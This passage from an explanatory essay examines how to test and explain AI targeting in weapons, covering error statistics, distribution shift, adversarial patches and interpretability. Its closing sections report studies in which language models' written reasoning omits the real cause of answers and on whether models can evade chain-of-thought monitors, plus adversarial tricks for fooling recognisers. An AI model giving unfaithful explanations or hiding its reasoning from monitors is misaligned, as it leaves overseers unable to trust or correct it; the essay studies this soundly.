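so slightly more than half of what it flags is civilian. Its maker could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99%, because the network classifies about 990 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. The munition dives at the first object that passes its threshold. If it comes across the vehicles in random order, about half of all launches into this square will end at a civilian vehicle.

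Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps a great deal, but not as much as one might hope. The expected number of civilian vehicles flagged falls to about one, and the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. With the same false-alarm rate and only 40 tractors in the square, the chance was 4%. The network is identical in both places, so a test report that gives one overall error rate is of little use to a commander who does not know roughly how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

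### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that one error doesn't make another more likely, which can be badly misleading. The munition, for example, attacks only after ten consecutive high scores. If a tractor had an independent 10% chance of scoring high in each picture, the chance of ten high scores in a row would be one in 10 billion. But the ten pictures show the same tractor from nearly the same angle in the same light, so if it scores high once, it may well do so all ten times. The rule would then add hardly any protection.

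Test data have the same problem. For a study of military target recognition, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, used 3,316 frames of people and vehicles. The frames come from only 80 videos, about 41 frames to a video. Statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

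where *m* is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same video. Suppose a recogniser made no mistake on any of the 3,316 frames. If the errors were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.09%. With a correlation of 0.5, the frames are worth about 156 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.9%. If every frame in a video stands or falls together, there are really just 80 trials, and the bound is 3.7%. Only 13 of the videos show the ground from the air, as the munition would see it, and 13 clean trials rule out little more than an error rate above 21%.

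Correlation also changes the pattern of false alarms. Suppose 99 of the 990 civilian vehicles are vans of the same make, there is a 1% chance that the network mistakes this make for an armoured vehicle, and it never misreads anything else. The expected number of false alarms is still about one. The chance of any false alarm drops from 63% to 1%, but if one occurs, the network treats all 99 vans as targets, along with every other van of that make wherever an army has fielded the same network. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) notes that differences among human operators give some protection against a whole fleet failing at once. Munitions that share one network lack this protection, though their owner can test that network much more thoroughly than anyone could test every soldier.

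### Looking for conditions that break the weapon

Random trials are a slow way to find rare failures, so testers also search for them deliberately. They can take a picture of a vehicle that the network identifies correctly, then add dust, turn the vehicle, or cover part of it until the network's answer changes.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues give a good example of such a search in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025). They collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 types of military vehicle and tested several versions of CLIP, a family of networks that learns from internet pictures and their captions. They covered each picture with grey pixels in steps of 5%, from nothing to everything. Some patterns were solid bars, like tree trunks in front of a vehicle, and others were fine streaks or dots that stood for rain and snow. The pattern mattered as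 much as the amount. One network recognised 81% of the vehicles in clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when bars covered about 80% of the picture, but by 60 points when rain covered the same area, a drop that a test using only large obstacles would have missed.

Their results on retraining are more surprising. Without special training, one network recognised 55.6% of the vehicles in clear pictures. After the researchers trained its final layer on military vehicles, it recognised 88.0%. Their measure of robustness is the average accuracy over all levels of cover, as a share of the accuracy in clear pictures, and for simulated snow this fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. It would be easy to conclude that retraining made the network worse in snow. But multiplying the figures out gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after it. The retrained network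 was no worse in snow. Its score in clear pictures had simply become a much poorer guide to its score in snow, so it was more reliable in good conditions and less technically predictable. (van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences like the one between 30% and 32% mean little.)

Failures found in this way should not count towards the estimated error rate, because the testers chose those conditions for being difficult. A long search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it does not provide an error rate either. Testers therefore need both the random trials, to estimate the rate, and the search, to identify conditions to avoid.

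The US Department of Defense has begun to set out official methods for this testing. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. On an undated web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for the guidebook accepts that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools for it are still emerging.

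### Testing the crew's forecasts

Counting errors measures reliability, but a commander also needs operational predictability. That depends on how well people can anticipate what the weapon will do, so testers have to test the people too. They could show a trained crew 100 recorded scenes, ask which objects the munition will attack in each, and compare the crew's answers with what the munition then does.

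The crew's score would need a baseline. If the munition attacks something in only 10 of the 100 scenes, a person who always answers "no attack" will be right 90 times without knowing anything about the weapon. Testers should therefore look mainly at how many of the 10 attacks the crew predicted, and how many attacks it predicted that didn't happen. A crew that predicts the attacks on tanks but none of those on tractors knows what the munition is meant to attack but not what it attacks by mistake.

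### When the field differs from the test

The bounds hold only if conditions in use resemble those in the trials. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift, all of which the munition could meet:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs change. Snow covers the fields, and tractors no longer look as they did in the summer photographs.
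- In a label shift, the mixture of objects changes, though each type looks the same as before. Most of the tanks withdraw, and a square that held 100 of them now holds 10.
- In a concept shift, the same picture needs a different answer. The crew's own side captures some enemy tanks and starts to drive them.
- In a contextual shift, the surroundings change how things behave. A bridge closes, and all the civilian traffic moves to a road that used to carry only military vehicles.

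Snow is the obvious danger because it can raise the error rate for each vehicle. When the tanks withdraw, that rate does not change, but a larger share of the attacks are wrongful because a smaller share of the vehicles are tanks. A network could pass every test of image recognition and still do great harm after such a label shift.

The best-known military example is an experimental target recogniser tested by the US Air Force. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described it to Defense One in 2021 (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). At first the program worked with a sensor that searched at an angle for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was accurate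 "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

People often cite this case for more than it can support. Military Times describes the 25% as a result in "real conditions", but the original report describes a test with a second sensor and doesn't give the number of images or the test procedure. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them. It is also unclear whether Simpson meant that the program's scores averaged 90% or that it gave high scores in 90% of cases. On either reading, if the munition's network gave similarly high scores to wrong answers, its attack threshold of 0.90 would prevent few mistakes.

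Liezenga and colleagues provide better evidence of how recognisers perform on images unlike those they were trained on. They tested publicly available detectors from eight families, nearly all trained on everyday civilian pictures, on new military footage from France and Norway. The footage had never been public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a score is not the percentage of objects recognised. The best detector scored 29.3% under a fairly loose rule for how closely a detection had to fit the object. Under a stricter rule, no detector scored above 10% on small objects seen from the air.

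Liezenga and colleagues also retrained the detectors on drone pictures of Chinese cities. For one detector, this raised the score on aerial footage from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered the score on ground footage from 26.9% to 18.9%. Retraining can therefore improve a system in some conditions and worsen it in others, so testers need to repeat the tests it had already passed.

These scores make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. Some detections counted as poor only because the box around a tank left out its gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a crew. But the test was too easy in one respect, because it put tanks and cars into a single "vehicle" class. All the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one, so the effects of angle and place are hard to separate. The study gives good reason not to trust a civilian recogniser with military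 targets, but it does not show how well a recogniser would do after training on plenty of military pictures, which Liezenga and colleagues consider essential.

Such pictures are hard to get. Defense One points out that armed forces may have many images of one kind, such as satellite pictures, and very few of any other. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but no one can easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle.

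How suddenly performance falls is less clear. Engineers often call AI brittle, meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks down outside them. Lohn disputes both claims. In the 2020 experiments, accuracy fell gradually as the pictures became less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of people, and even on familiar pictures it was well below what safety engineers usually require. A gradual fall would help testers, because results in light snow would give some warning about performance in heavy snow. But Simpson's recogniser suggests that a change of sensor or angle can suddenly make a system's inputs very different from its training data.

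A weapon might also check for itself whether conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) considers software that does this for models on board drones, where it must work quickly and with little computing power. Lohn objects that detecting an unfamiliar scene gives little idea of what the main network will do with it, so the check helps mostly when the system has a safe fallback. The munition has one, since it can disarm itself and crash at the chosen point. The check would also have its own error rate, which testers would have to estimate for kinds of change they may not have thought of.

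### An enemy who chooses the input

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a network's weak points. Suppose that one paint pattern in 10,000 makes a bus look like an armoured vehicle to the network. Testers who choose 3,000 patterns at random will probably miss it, and they will correctly report that such patterns are rare. But an enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every bus in a city. The bound on the error rate applies to the average over the test conditions, so it may not hold when an enemy chooses the worst of them.

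Puscas describes one such pattern in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 UNIDIR report. Researchers slightly changed the surface of a 3D-printed turtle so that a network classified it as a rifle from various angles and in different light. An enemy could find such patterns without the designers' files. Puscas explains that an attacker who records enough of a model's inputs and outputs can build a close copy of it. An enemy who recovered an unexploded munition could run as many trials on it as its makers did.

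An enemy can hide a tank more easily than disguise a bus, because hiding the tank only requires pushing its score below the detection threshold. *ARMOR* (2026) tests adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to fool a network, against software that detects objects from the air. In pictures with simulated bad weather, patches lowered an undefended detector's confidence from 0.47 to 0.23, and lowered the confidence of a detector with further training from 0.65 to about 0.35. With the study's training method, which exposes the network to random patches, confidence stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 under a range of attacks. The lowest figure came from an attack designed to defeat that defence.

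This kind of training helps, but a defence that works against known attacks may not work against new ones. A score of 0.48 is far below the munition's threshold of 0.90, although scores from different networks are not strictly comparable. If the patches only hid tanks, the munition would waste a flight and no civilian would be directly harmed. The defence would matter more if it also kept the munition from mistaking a bus for a tank, and testers would have to test that separately.

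### Long missions and several weapons

Small risks add up over time. If the munition has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful attack in each half hour, the chance of at least one wrongful attack over a campaign of 1,000 half-hour flights is 63%. A version that could stay up for six hours would have a chance of about 1.2% on each flight, even if nothing else changed. But a six-hour flight that starts at noon could end at dusk, so half-hour trials at midday would be poor evidence for it. A long war also changes the landscape, as burnt-out vehicles collect along the roads and crews invent new camouflage, so the training photographs become steadily less representative.

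Lohn compares the reliability of image recognition with the levels that safety standards require of other machines. The least demanding aviation level with a numerical limit allows about one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that classifies ten pictures a second would classify 36 million in that time, so it would have to be right 99.999997% of the time. This test is too strict for the munition, because one wrong picture doesn't trigger an attack and errors tend to come in runs. But a standard based on hours is still hard to meet. Lohn lists weapons targeting among the aviation functions whose levels allow one failure in 1,000 to 100,000 hours. By the rule of 3/*n*, testers would need about 3,000 hours without a failure to demonstrate the least demanding of these levels and 300,000 to demonstrate the most demanding.

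Testing gets harder when several weapons work together. The earlier example of two munitions that lower each other's thresholds involved a single interaction. If 20 munitions share data and each can be in one of five modes, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations of modes. Most will never occur or will make no difference, but testers have no sure way of telling which ones matter. Each trial must also launch the whole group, so 3,000 trials would take 60,000 launches. Spazian and colleagues warn that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system may meet in a complex environment. They add that backup systems, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, can make the whole system more complicated or harder for operators to oversee.

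Testers can foresee some of the ways an autonomous system may fail. For example, they can expect that a network trained on summer photographs may fail in snow, and they can measure how much worse it performs there. Holland Michel's description of these failure modes as "unforeseeable", in a UNIDIR announcement, therefore seems too strong. But testers cannot show that they have foreseen every failure. This is a particular worry with groups of weapons, where a failure may not appear until several of them fly together.

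### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. A computer can simulate 100,000 flights of the munition in a few days, put a bus full of passengers in its path without risk to anyone, and repeat a scene in 40 kinds of light while keeping everything else the same. Testers can also rerun every past failure whenever the developers change the software. Wiesbrock recommends combining statistical tests with simulation because collecting and labelling enough real pictures takes so long.

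The resulting error rate is for simulated conditions, which can differ from real ones. Van Woerden and colleagues simulated snow as grey dots one to three pixels across, but real snow also lies on the ground, hides a vehicle's tracks and changes the light. Their experiment is good evidence that these networks handle fine, scattered obstructions poorly, but it doesn't establish an error rate for a winter battlefield. A more expensive simulator would draw better snow, though its images might still differ from photographs in ways that people can't see but that affect the network.

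Suppose the munition completes 100,000 simulated flights without an error, which puts the upper bound on its error rate in simulation at 0.003%. Suppose also that 5% of real flights involve conditions the simulator leaves out, perhaps because nobody thought of them. Without any evidence of how the munition behaves in those conditions, its overall error rate could be as high as 5%, and another million simulated flights would not lower that figure. But 300 real flights without an error, chosen at random from the conditions of use, would lower the bound to 1%, because they would include some of the conditions the simulator leaves out.

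Testers can check a simulator against reality. They might fly 200 real missions, rebuild each one in the simulator, and compare the network's scores object by object. If the scores differ widely, the simulated results are of little use. If they agree, testers have grounds to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but less reason to trust it for a town if all 200 flights took place over farmland.

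The testers' simulator should be independent of the developers'. Real pictures of enemy weapons are scarce, so developers increasingly train image-recognition networks on simulated ones. A network may learn to rely on a quirk of the simulator, such as edges that are always slightly too sharp. If the testers use the same simulator, their pictures will have the same quirk, and the network's score will be a poor measure of how well it recognises real weapons.

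Simulation is most useful for finding failures, comparing software versions, and deciding which real flights are worth their cost. It can support a claimed error rate when real trials have confirmed its results under the same conditions. It is least reliable for predicting how a weapon will perform against a clever opponent, because testers can program only the tricks they know or can invent.

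## Finding out why a weapon acts as it does

Suppose the munition dives at a tractor during a trial, after the network has scored it at about 0.93 in ten consecutive images. The testers have counted the error but also want to know its cause, because a network that mistakes front loaders for gun barrels will fail on different farms from one that responds to clouds of dust. Engineers have several ways to look for the cause. Some give solid evidence about the network, but others produce convincing pictures that would look much the same whatever the network had learned.

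### Who needs to understand what

*Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) traces a chain from developers, through the people who buy and evaluate a weapon, to its commander and operator. Legal reviewers take part in the evaluation, and investigators become involved after something has gone wrong. All of them want to understand the weapon, but they ask different questions and have very different amounts of time (the times below are rough).

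| Who | Question about the munition | Time to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What in the network or its training photographs led to this mistake, and how do we correct it? | Months |
| Tester | In which other conditions will it make the same mistake? | Weeks to months |
| Legal reviewer | Can a crew direct it at military objectives, and under what restrictions? | Weeks to months |
| Commander | What is it likely to attack in this square during the next half hour? | Minutes to hours |
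| Operator | Should I cancel this dive? | Seconds |
| Investigator | Why did it attack that bus, and will the other munitions do the same? | Months to years |

Developers and investigators need to know what caused a mistake because they have to stop it from happening again. Testers and reviewers can do much of their work with error rates, but knowing the cause of an error helps them see where to look for more. The commander mainly needs to know what the weapon is likely to do, and Article 36 accepts that this doesn't require a programmer's knowledge.

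The operator has the least use for an explanation. If the munition covers the last 1,000 metres of its dive at 50 metres per second, the operator has 20 seconds. That is enough time to see on the video that the target is a tractor, but probably not to study why the network classified it as a tank.

*A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) reports that panellists at a UN webinar in May 2026 called explainability an unsolved problem for neural networks, but considered traceability necessary for working out how a system fails and what it is suited to.

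*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that once a system leaves development, engineers and managers also use explanations to justify its outputs to customers and decision-makers. A manufacturer has an interest in such explanations, which can reassure a buyer without being accurate.

### Models simple enough to read

Developers can avoid some of the problem by building a model that people can read. Richard's panellists made an exception for decision trees, which reach a result through a series of explicit questions. Suppose a tree checks whether each object the munition detects is between 5 and 10 metres long, has tracks, has a turret and has a gun barrel. The munition attacks only if all four answers are yes. A legal reviewer can read this rule in a few seconds and notice, for example, that it makes no exception for a tank whose crew has surrendered.

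A camera supplies only pixels, and in practice the recogniser that detects a turret in them will usually be another neural network. The decision tree therefore moves much of the opacity into smaller recognisers without removing it. This is still an improvement, because if the munition attacks a combine harvester, testers can see from the log that the turret recogniser went wrong (perhaps by mistaking the grain tank for a turret) and run thousands of pictures through that recogniser alone. There is a separate dispute over whether readable designs have to be less accurate.

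A tree can also be too large to read. With 20 questions in a row, it may have 2²⁰, or about a million, endpoints. People can misjudge even short rules. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann gave 62 people sets of rules for an agent in a simple capture-the-flag game, written in a formal notation for what must happen and when. The participants had to judge whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve rules that did not work, and those who already knew such notations were often overconfident. The four questions about tanks are much easier to follow, but a real weapon would also need rules about time limits, boundaries and cancelled attacks.

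### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map shows which parts of a picture affected the network's score, without changing the network. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of the tractor picture with a grey square 40 pixels wide, run the network again, and note how far the score falls. The software then moves the square along and repeats this. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 16 × 16 = 256 positions for the square, so the map takes 256 runs. The map shows in red the places where the score fell most.

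A faster method uses calculus. For each pixel value *x*ᵢ, the software works out how much the score *s* would change if that value rose very slightly:

influence of pixel *i* = |∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|

One backward pass through the network, using much the same arithmetic as training, calculates how strongly each pixel influences the score. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes. A pixel may have helped raise the score a great deal, yet changing it slightly may now have almost no effect, just as one more vote makes no difference to a candidate who is already far ahead.

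Heat maps also show only where the influential pixels are, so people have to guess how the network used them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical, though one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think the network recognized dogs in a sensible way. If the front loader shows up red in the tractor picture, the network may be mistaking it for a gun barrel, or it may be responding to the mud on it.

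In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They made maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and made the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explained the trained network should have changed a lot. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without training. Plain gradient maps, made with the formula above, did change. That is reassuring, but a map can depend on the network and still lead people to the wrong conclusion.

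The munition's heat maps may be even less dependable in snow or an unfamiliar town. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write from experience of Dutch defence research that the explainability of object detectors depends heavily on the model, the training data and the setting, and often degrades when the data shift, though they give no figures. If they are right, the heat maps would be least dependable in the conditions where people most need them.

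### Changing the picture to change the verdict

A counterfactual test alters something in the picture and checks whether the verdict changes. The grey square is a crude version. A better test removes things that a person would recognise. Suppose the developers edit the tractor picture and get these invented scores:

| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 |
| Without the front loader | 0.92 |
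| Without the dust behind the tractor | 0.91 |
| Without either | 0.30 |

The munition's threshold is 0.90, so it would still attack if only the loader or only the dust were missing. A developer who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered, when either is enough. Testing every combination of ten features takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, pictures. A computer can do this easily, but somebody has to think of the features first.

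This kind of test needs less interpretation than a heat map, because the network actually gives the edited picture a score of 0.30. The main weakness is that software that paints out the loader may leave a smudge, which may itself lower the score. Developers can check this by putting a similar smudge elsewhere on the tractor or, better, by photographing a real tractor with and without its loader. They also need to repeat the test on many tractors, since one result may be a fluke.

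Software can search automatically for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, but the result is often a pattern across hundreds of pixels that is too faint for anyone to see. A commander can do nothing with the fact that the munition would have spared the tractor if 300 pixels had been slightly darker, though an enemy might exploit it. Developers can instead restrict the search to changes that people recognise, such as the season, the angle or a missing part.

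### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also study what happens between the pixels and the score. The middle layers of the network turn each picture into thousands of numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything familiar, because it may be high for tank tracks, ploughed fields and window blinds alike. Engineers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list of numbers *h* as a sum of patterns *d*, using only a few patterns for any one picture:

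*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*d*ₖ, where most of the *a* values are zero

The engineers then look at the pictures with the highest values of a particular *a*. If nearly all of them show a vehicle trailing dust, they might label the corresponding pattern "dust trail". To test the label, they subtract the pattern from the numbers for new pictures and let the network finish its calculation. If the scores of vehicles trailing dust fall and other scores stay the same, the label is probably about right.

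Most of the munition's training photographs show dry country in summer, where moving tanks raise dust. If testers discover that the network relies on the dust, they should expect it to miss tanks on wet ground and to attack farm vehicles on dry tracks, and they can check for both errors in the field.

OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) examined CLIP, the family of networks that van Woerden and colleagues later tested on partly covered military vehicles. It found that some units inside the network responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The researchers suspected that writing could therefore override the rest of a picture, so they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. The network classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Anyone testing a weapon with a recogniser based on CLIP would therefore know to check whether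 it misclassifies a tank with "school bus" painted on its side.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to language models with random weights, in a test much like the 2018 study's test of heat maps. The patterns they found scored about as high on an automatic measure of interpretability as those from trained models. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler statistical method at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. Both results concern language models, so they are only indirect evidence about image recognisers. They are still a good reason to give a neatly labelled pattern little weight until someone has removed it and seen the classification change.

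### Whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Scott Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes its aim that soldiers should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The programme ended in 2021, and Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021) that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations tended to be most helpful when the AI was wrong.

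Users' liking for explanations is weak evidence that explanations help, and even a rise in users' overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a crew supervises 100 dives, 90 at tanks and 10 at civilian vehicles (the figures are again invented). Without explanations, the crew cancels 9 dives at tanks and 6 at civilian vehicles, so it makes the right decision 87 times. With explanations, it trusts the munition more and cancels only 1 dive at a tank and 2 at civilian vehicles. It now makes the right decision 91 times, but the number of civilian vehicles it lets the munition hit doubles from 4 to 8.

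Few researchers check for effects like this. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), a study funded by the US defence department, found any kind of study with people in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Its keyword search must have missed some, but even five times as many would be under 4%.

Testers could check whether explanations help crews anticipate the munition's behavior by extending the forecasting test, in which a crew predicts what the weapon will attack in recorded scenes. Half of the crews would study explanations of the network's past outputs, and the others would spend the same time watching more recordings. All of the crews would then forecast the weapon's attacks in new scenes. If the crews that studied explanations did not predict more of the wrongful attacks than the others, there would be little reason to provide explanations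 in the field.

### Wood's case against explanations for users

Wood argues that explainability mainly helps the people who design weapons and correct their faults, and does little for those who use them in battle. The argument depends on how closely someone supervises the weapon:

- If nobody supervises it, nobody can read its explanations during the attack. Explanations prepared in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light it might meet, so they would be either incomplete or too long to use.
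- If somebody does supervise it, a short explanation will leave out many of the subtle factors behind a decision. A long one will take too much time, and may be intelligible only to a computer scientist.

Wood adds that explanations could do harm. An army might come to believe that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides explanations, or it might treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment.

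Wood would rather have crews get to know a weapon as a handler knows a dog. Wood's dog, Buddy, has six distinguishable sniffs, including one for when he suspects there is food nearby and another for when he knows there is. Describing these to a stranger would not help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist may understand better than the handler why dogs behave as they do, but be worse at predicting what this dog will do next. Wood also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Everything about the ship's combat system could in principle be explained. Wood blames poor cooperation between the crew and its machines, and between different units.

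This argument is persuasive for an operator with 20 seconds to decide. The comparison with dogs is less helpful for the munition. A handler may spend years with one dog, while a munition that finds a target flies only once. Its crew can practise on recorded scenes, and because every munition has the same network, what they learn applies to all of them, unlike what a handler learns about one dog. But if the developers retrain the network, the crew's feel for the old version may mislead them. Crews also learn only about the conditions they practise in. A crew that trained all summer might never notice that the network relies on dust. An engineer who examined the network's internal patterns might notice, and could send every crew a one-line warning about wet ground.

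Wood could accept this, because it gives engineers the explanation and the crew a forecast. Kwik and Van Engers had recommended much the same arrangement in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). They want developers to make models interpretable while building and testing them, and to turn the weaknesses they find into instructions for commanders about when not to use the weapon.

Wood's account is less useful to people who neither design nor use the weapon. Legal reviewers must judge a weapon before it has met most of the conditions it will face. If the developers can show that the network relies on tracks and turrets, reviewers have some reason to expect similar results in a region where nobody has tested the weapon. If it relies on dust, they have a reason to restrict its use. Investigators need more than a corrected fault, because they may have to establish whether the manufacturer knew of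 the problem or whether the commander ignored a warning about it. Wood does not deny any of this, and assumes that states review their weapons in good faith. Wood therefore makes a strong case against requiring explanations for operators in battle, but gives no reason to withhold them from reviewers and investigators.

Wood's later work with Andrew Rebera is somewhat more favourable to explanations for users. Wood and Rebera say that, by default, commanders should not deploy an opaque system, and that explainability can help them decide what limits to set when they do deploy one.

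Sullivan argues the opposite in an article for the Lieber Institute, that commanders themselves need explanations. The article's example is civilians, who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. A commander has to judge honestly from the available facts whether they are doing so, which is difficult if the facts are hidden inside a model. This is a good argument about software that recommends a target to a commander, but it applies less well to the munition, which attacks by itself and gives the commander no recommendation to assess.

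### Language models that help people choose targets

Software that recommends targets is a form of decision support, which Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* discusses separately from autonomous weapons. An explanation of a recommendation can help the person deciding on the attack catch a mistake, if the explanation is accurate and there is time to read it.

The best-known recent case is the American use of Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in the 2026 war against Iran. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on unnamed people familiar with the programme. They said that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets while the military prepared its strikes, supplied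 coordinates, and ranked the targets by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing the Guardian, that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The news agency IANS later wrote that Claude had helped to identify nearly 1,000 targets, but the March accounts give that figure for the strikes and report that the system suggested only "hundreds" of targets. They don't report how many of the suggested targets the military attacked, or what Claude did and what the rest of Maven did. The strikes averaged one every 86 seconds, but planners had worked on many of the targets beforehand, so the pace doesn't show how carefully people checked them.

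These accounts also do not describe an autonomous weapon. Just before the bombing began, the US government announced a ban on Anthropic's products and allowed six months to phase them out, after a dispute that was partly about fully autonomous weapons.

Investigating one of these strikes is a different problem from investigating the munition. The Decoder also reports that a missile hit a school in southern Iran and that state media reported 165 deaths, a figure outsiders could not verify at the time. Its account does not connect Maven to that strike. To find out whether Maven was involved, an investigator would need to know who or what had proposed the target, what intelligence the proposal drew on, how old that intelligence was, and who had checked it. With a good log, the investigator could learn all of this without anyone understanding the inside of a language model.

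A language model's explanation of its output may not describe the calculation behind that output. The model writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. If an analyst asks why it ranked a warehouse third, it generates new text in the same way. That text might cite fuel lorries that arrive every night, when the model would have ranked the warehouse third without them because one report called the building "critical".

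Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Another Anthropic study that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

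A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that on tasks hard enough to need written intermediate steps, models had difficulty concealing what they were doing. Comparing hundreds of sites across thousands of reports may be that hard, but a model can write a two-sentence justification of a finished ranking without such steps. All three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, so a military would have to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

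Analysts can run a simple version of the hint experiment themselves. They remove the reports about fuel lorries and ask the model for the ranking again several times, because its answers to the same question can vary. If the warehouse stays third, the reports were not decisive, whatever the model wrote about the lorries.

For most decisions, though, the analyst needs the evidence about the warehouse more than the model's reasons. Software can attach the dated photographs and reports behind each recommendation, so that a person can judge whether they show a military objective. The Lieber Institute's list of questions about opaque AI includes whether a human decision is tainted if it relies on output that no one can explain. If the officer has checked the target against the original sources, the model's opacity seems to matter much less. An officer who simply accepts the ranking relies on the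 model almost as completely as the munition's crew relies on its network. But a model can select six accurate reports about the fuel lorries and leave out a seventh that mentions families sheltering in the basement, so someone also has to search the files for what the model omitted.

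## Weighing predictability against understandability

Diplomats usually ask for weapons that are both predictable and understandable, but a weapon can have either property without the other. Engineers may also have to give up some of one property to get more of the other. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how often the weapon will operate in conditions in which it has not been tested.

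### Four combinations

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, count a system as predictable if people can foresee its outputs when they deploy it, whether or not those outputs follow logically from its workings. On this view, all four combinations are possible:

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | A ship's gun that fires at fast, close objects on the open sea | A contact mine drifting on ocean currents |
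| Hard to understand | A neural network with frozen weights, watching one desert road | A swarm in a city whose networks keep learning |

Several older weapons belong in the same category as the ship's gun. Wood mentions anti-radiation missiles and the close-in guns that destroy incoming missiles. Their crews can learn in an afternoon what triggers them.

The drifting mine follows an even simpler rule, since it explodes when a ship touches it. But currents can carry two mines that start side by side to very different places. If an error of 10 metres in the starting position doubled every day, it would grow to about 41 kilometres in twelve days. Understanding the detonator perfectly would not reduce that error. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines dealt with this problem by allowing unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person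 who laid them.

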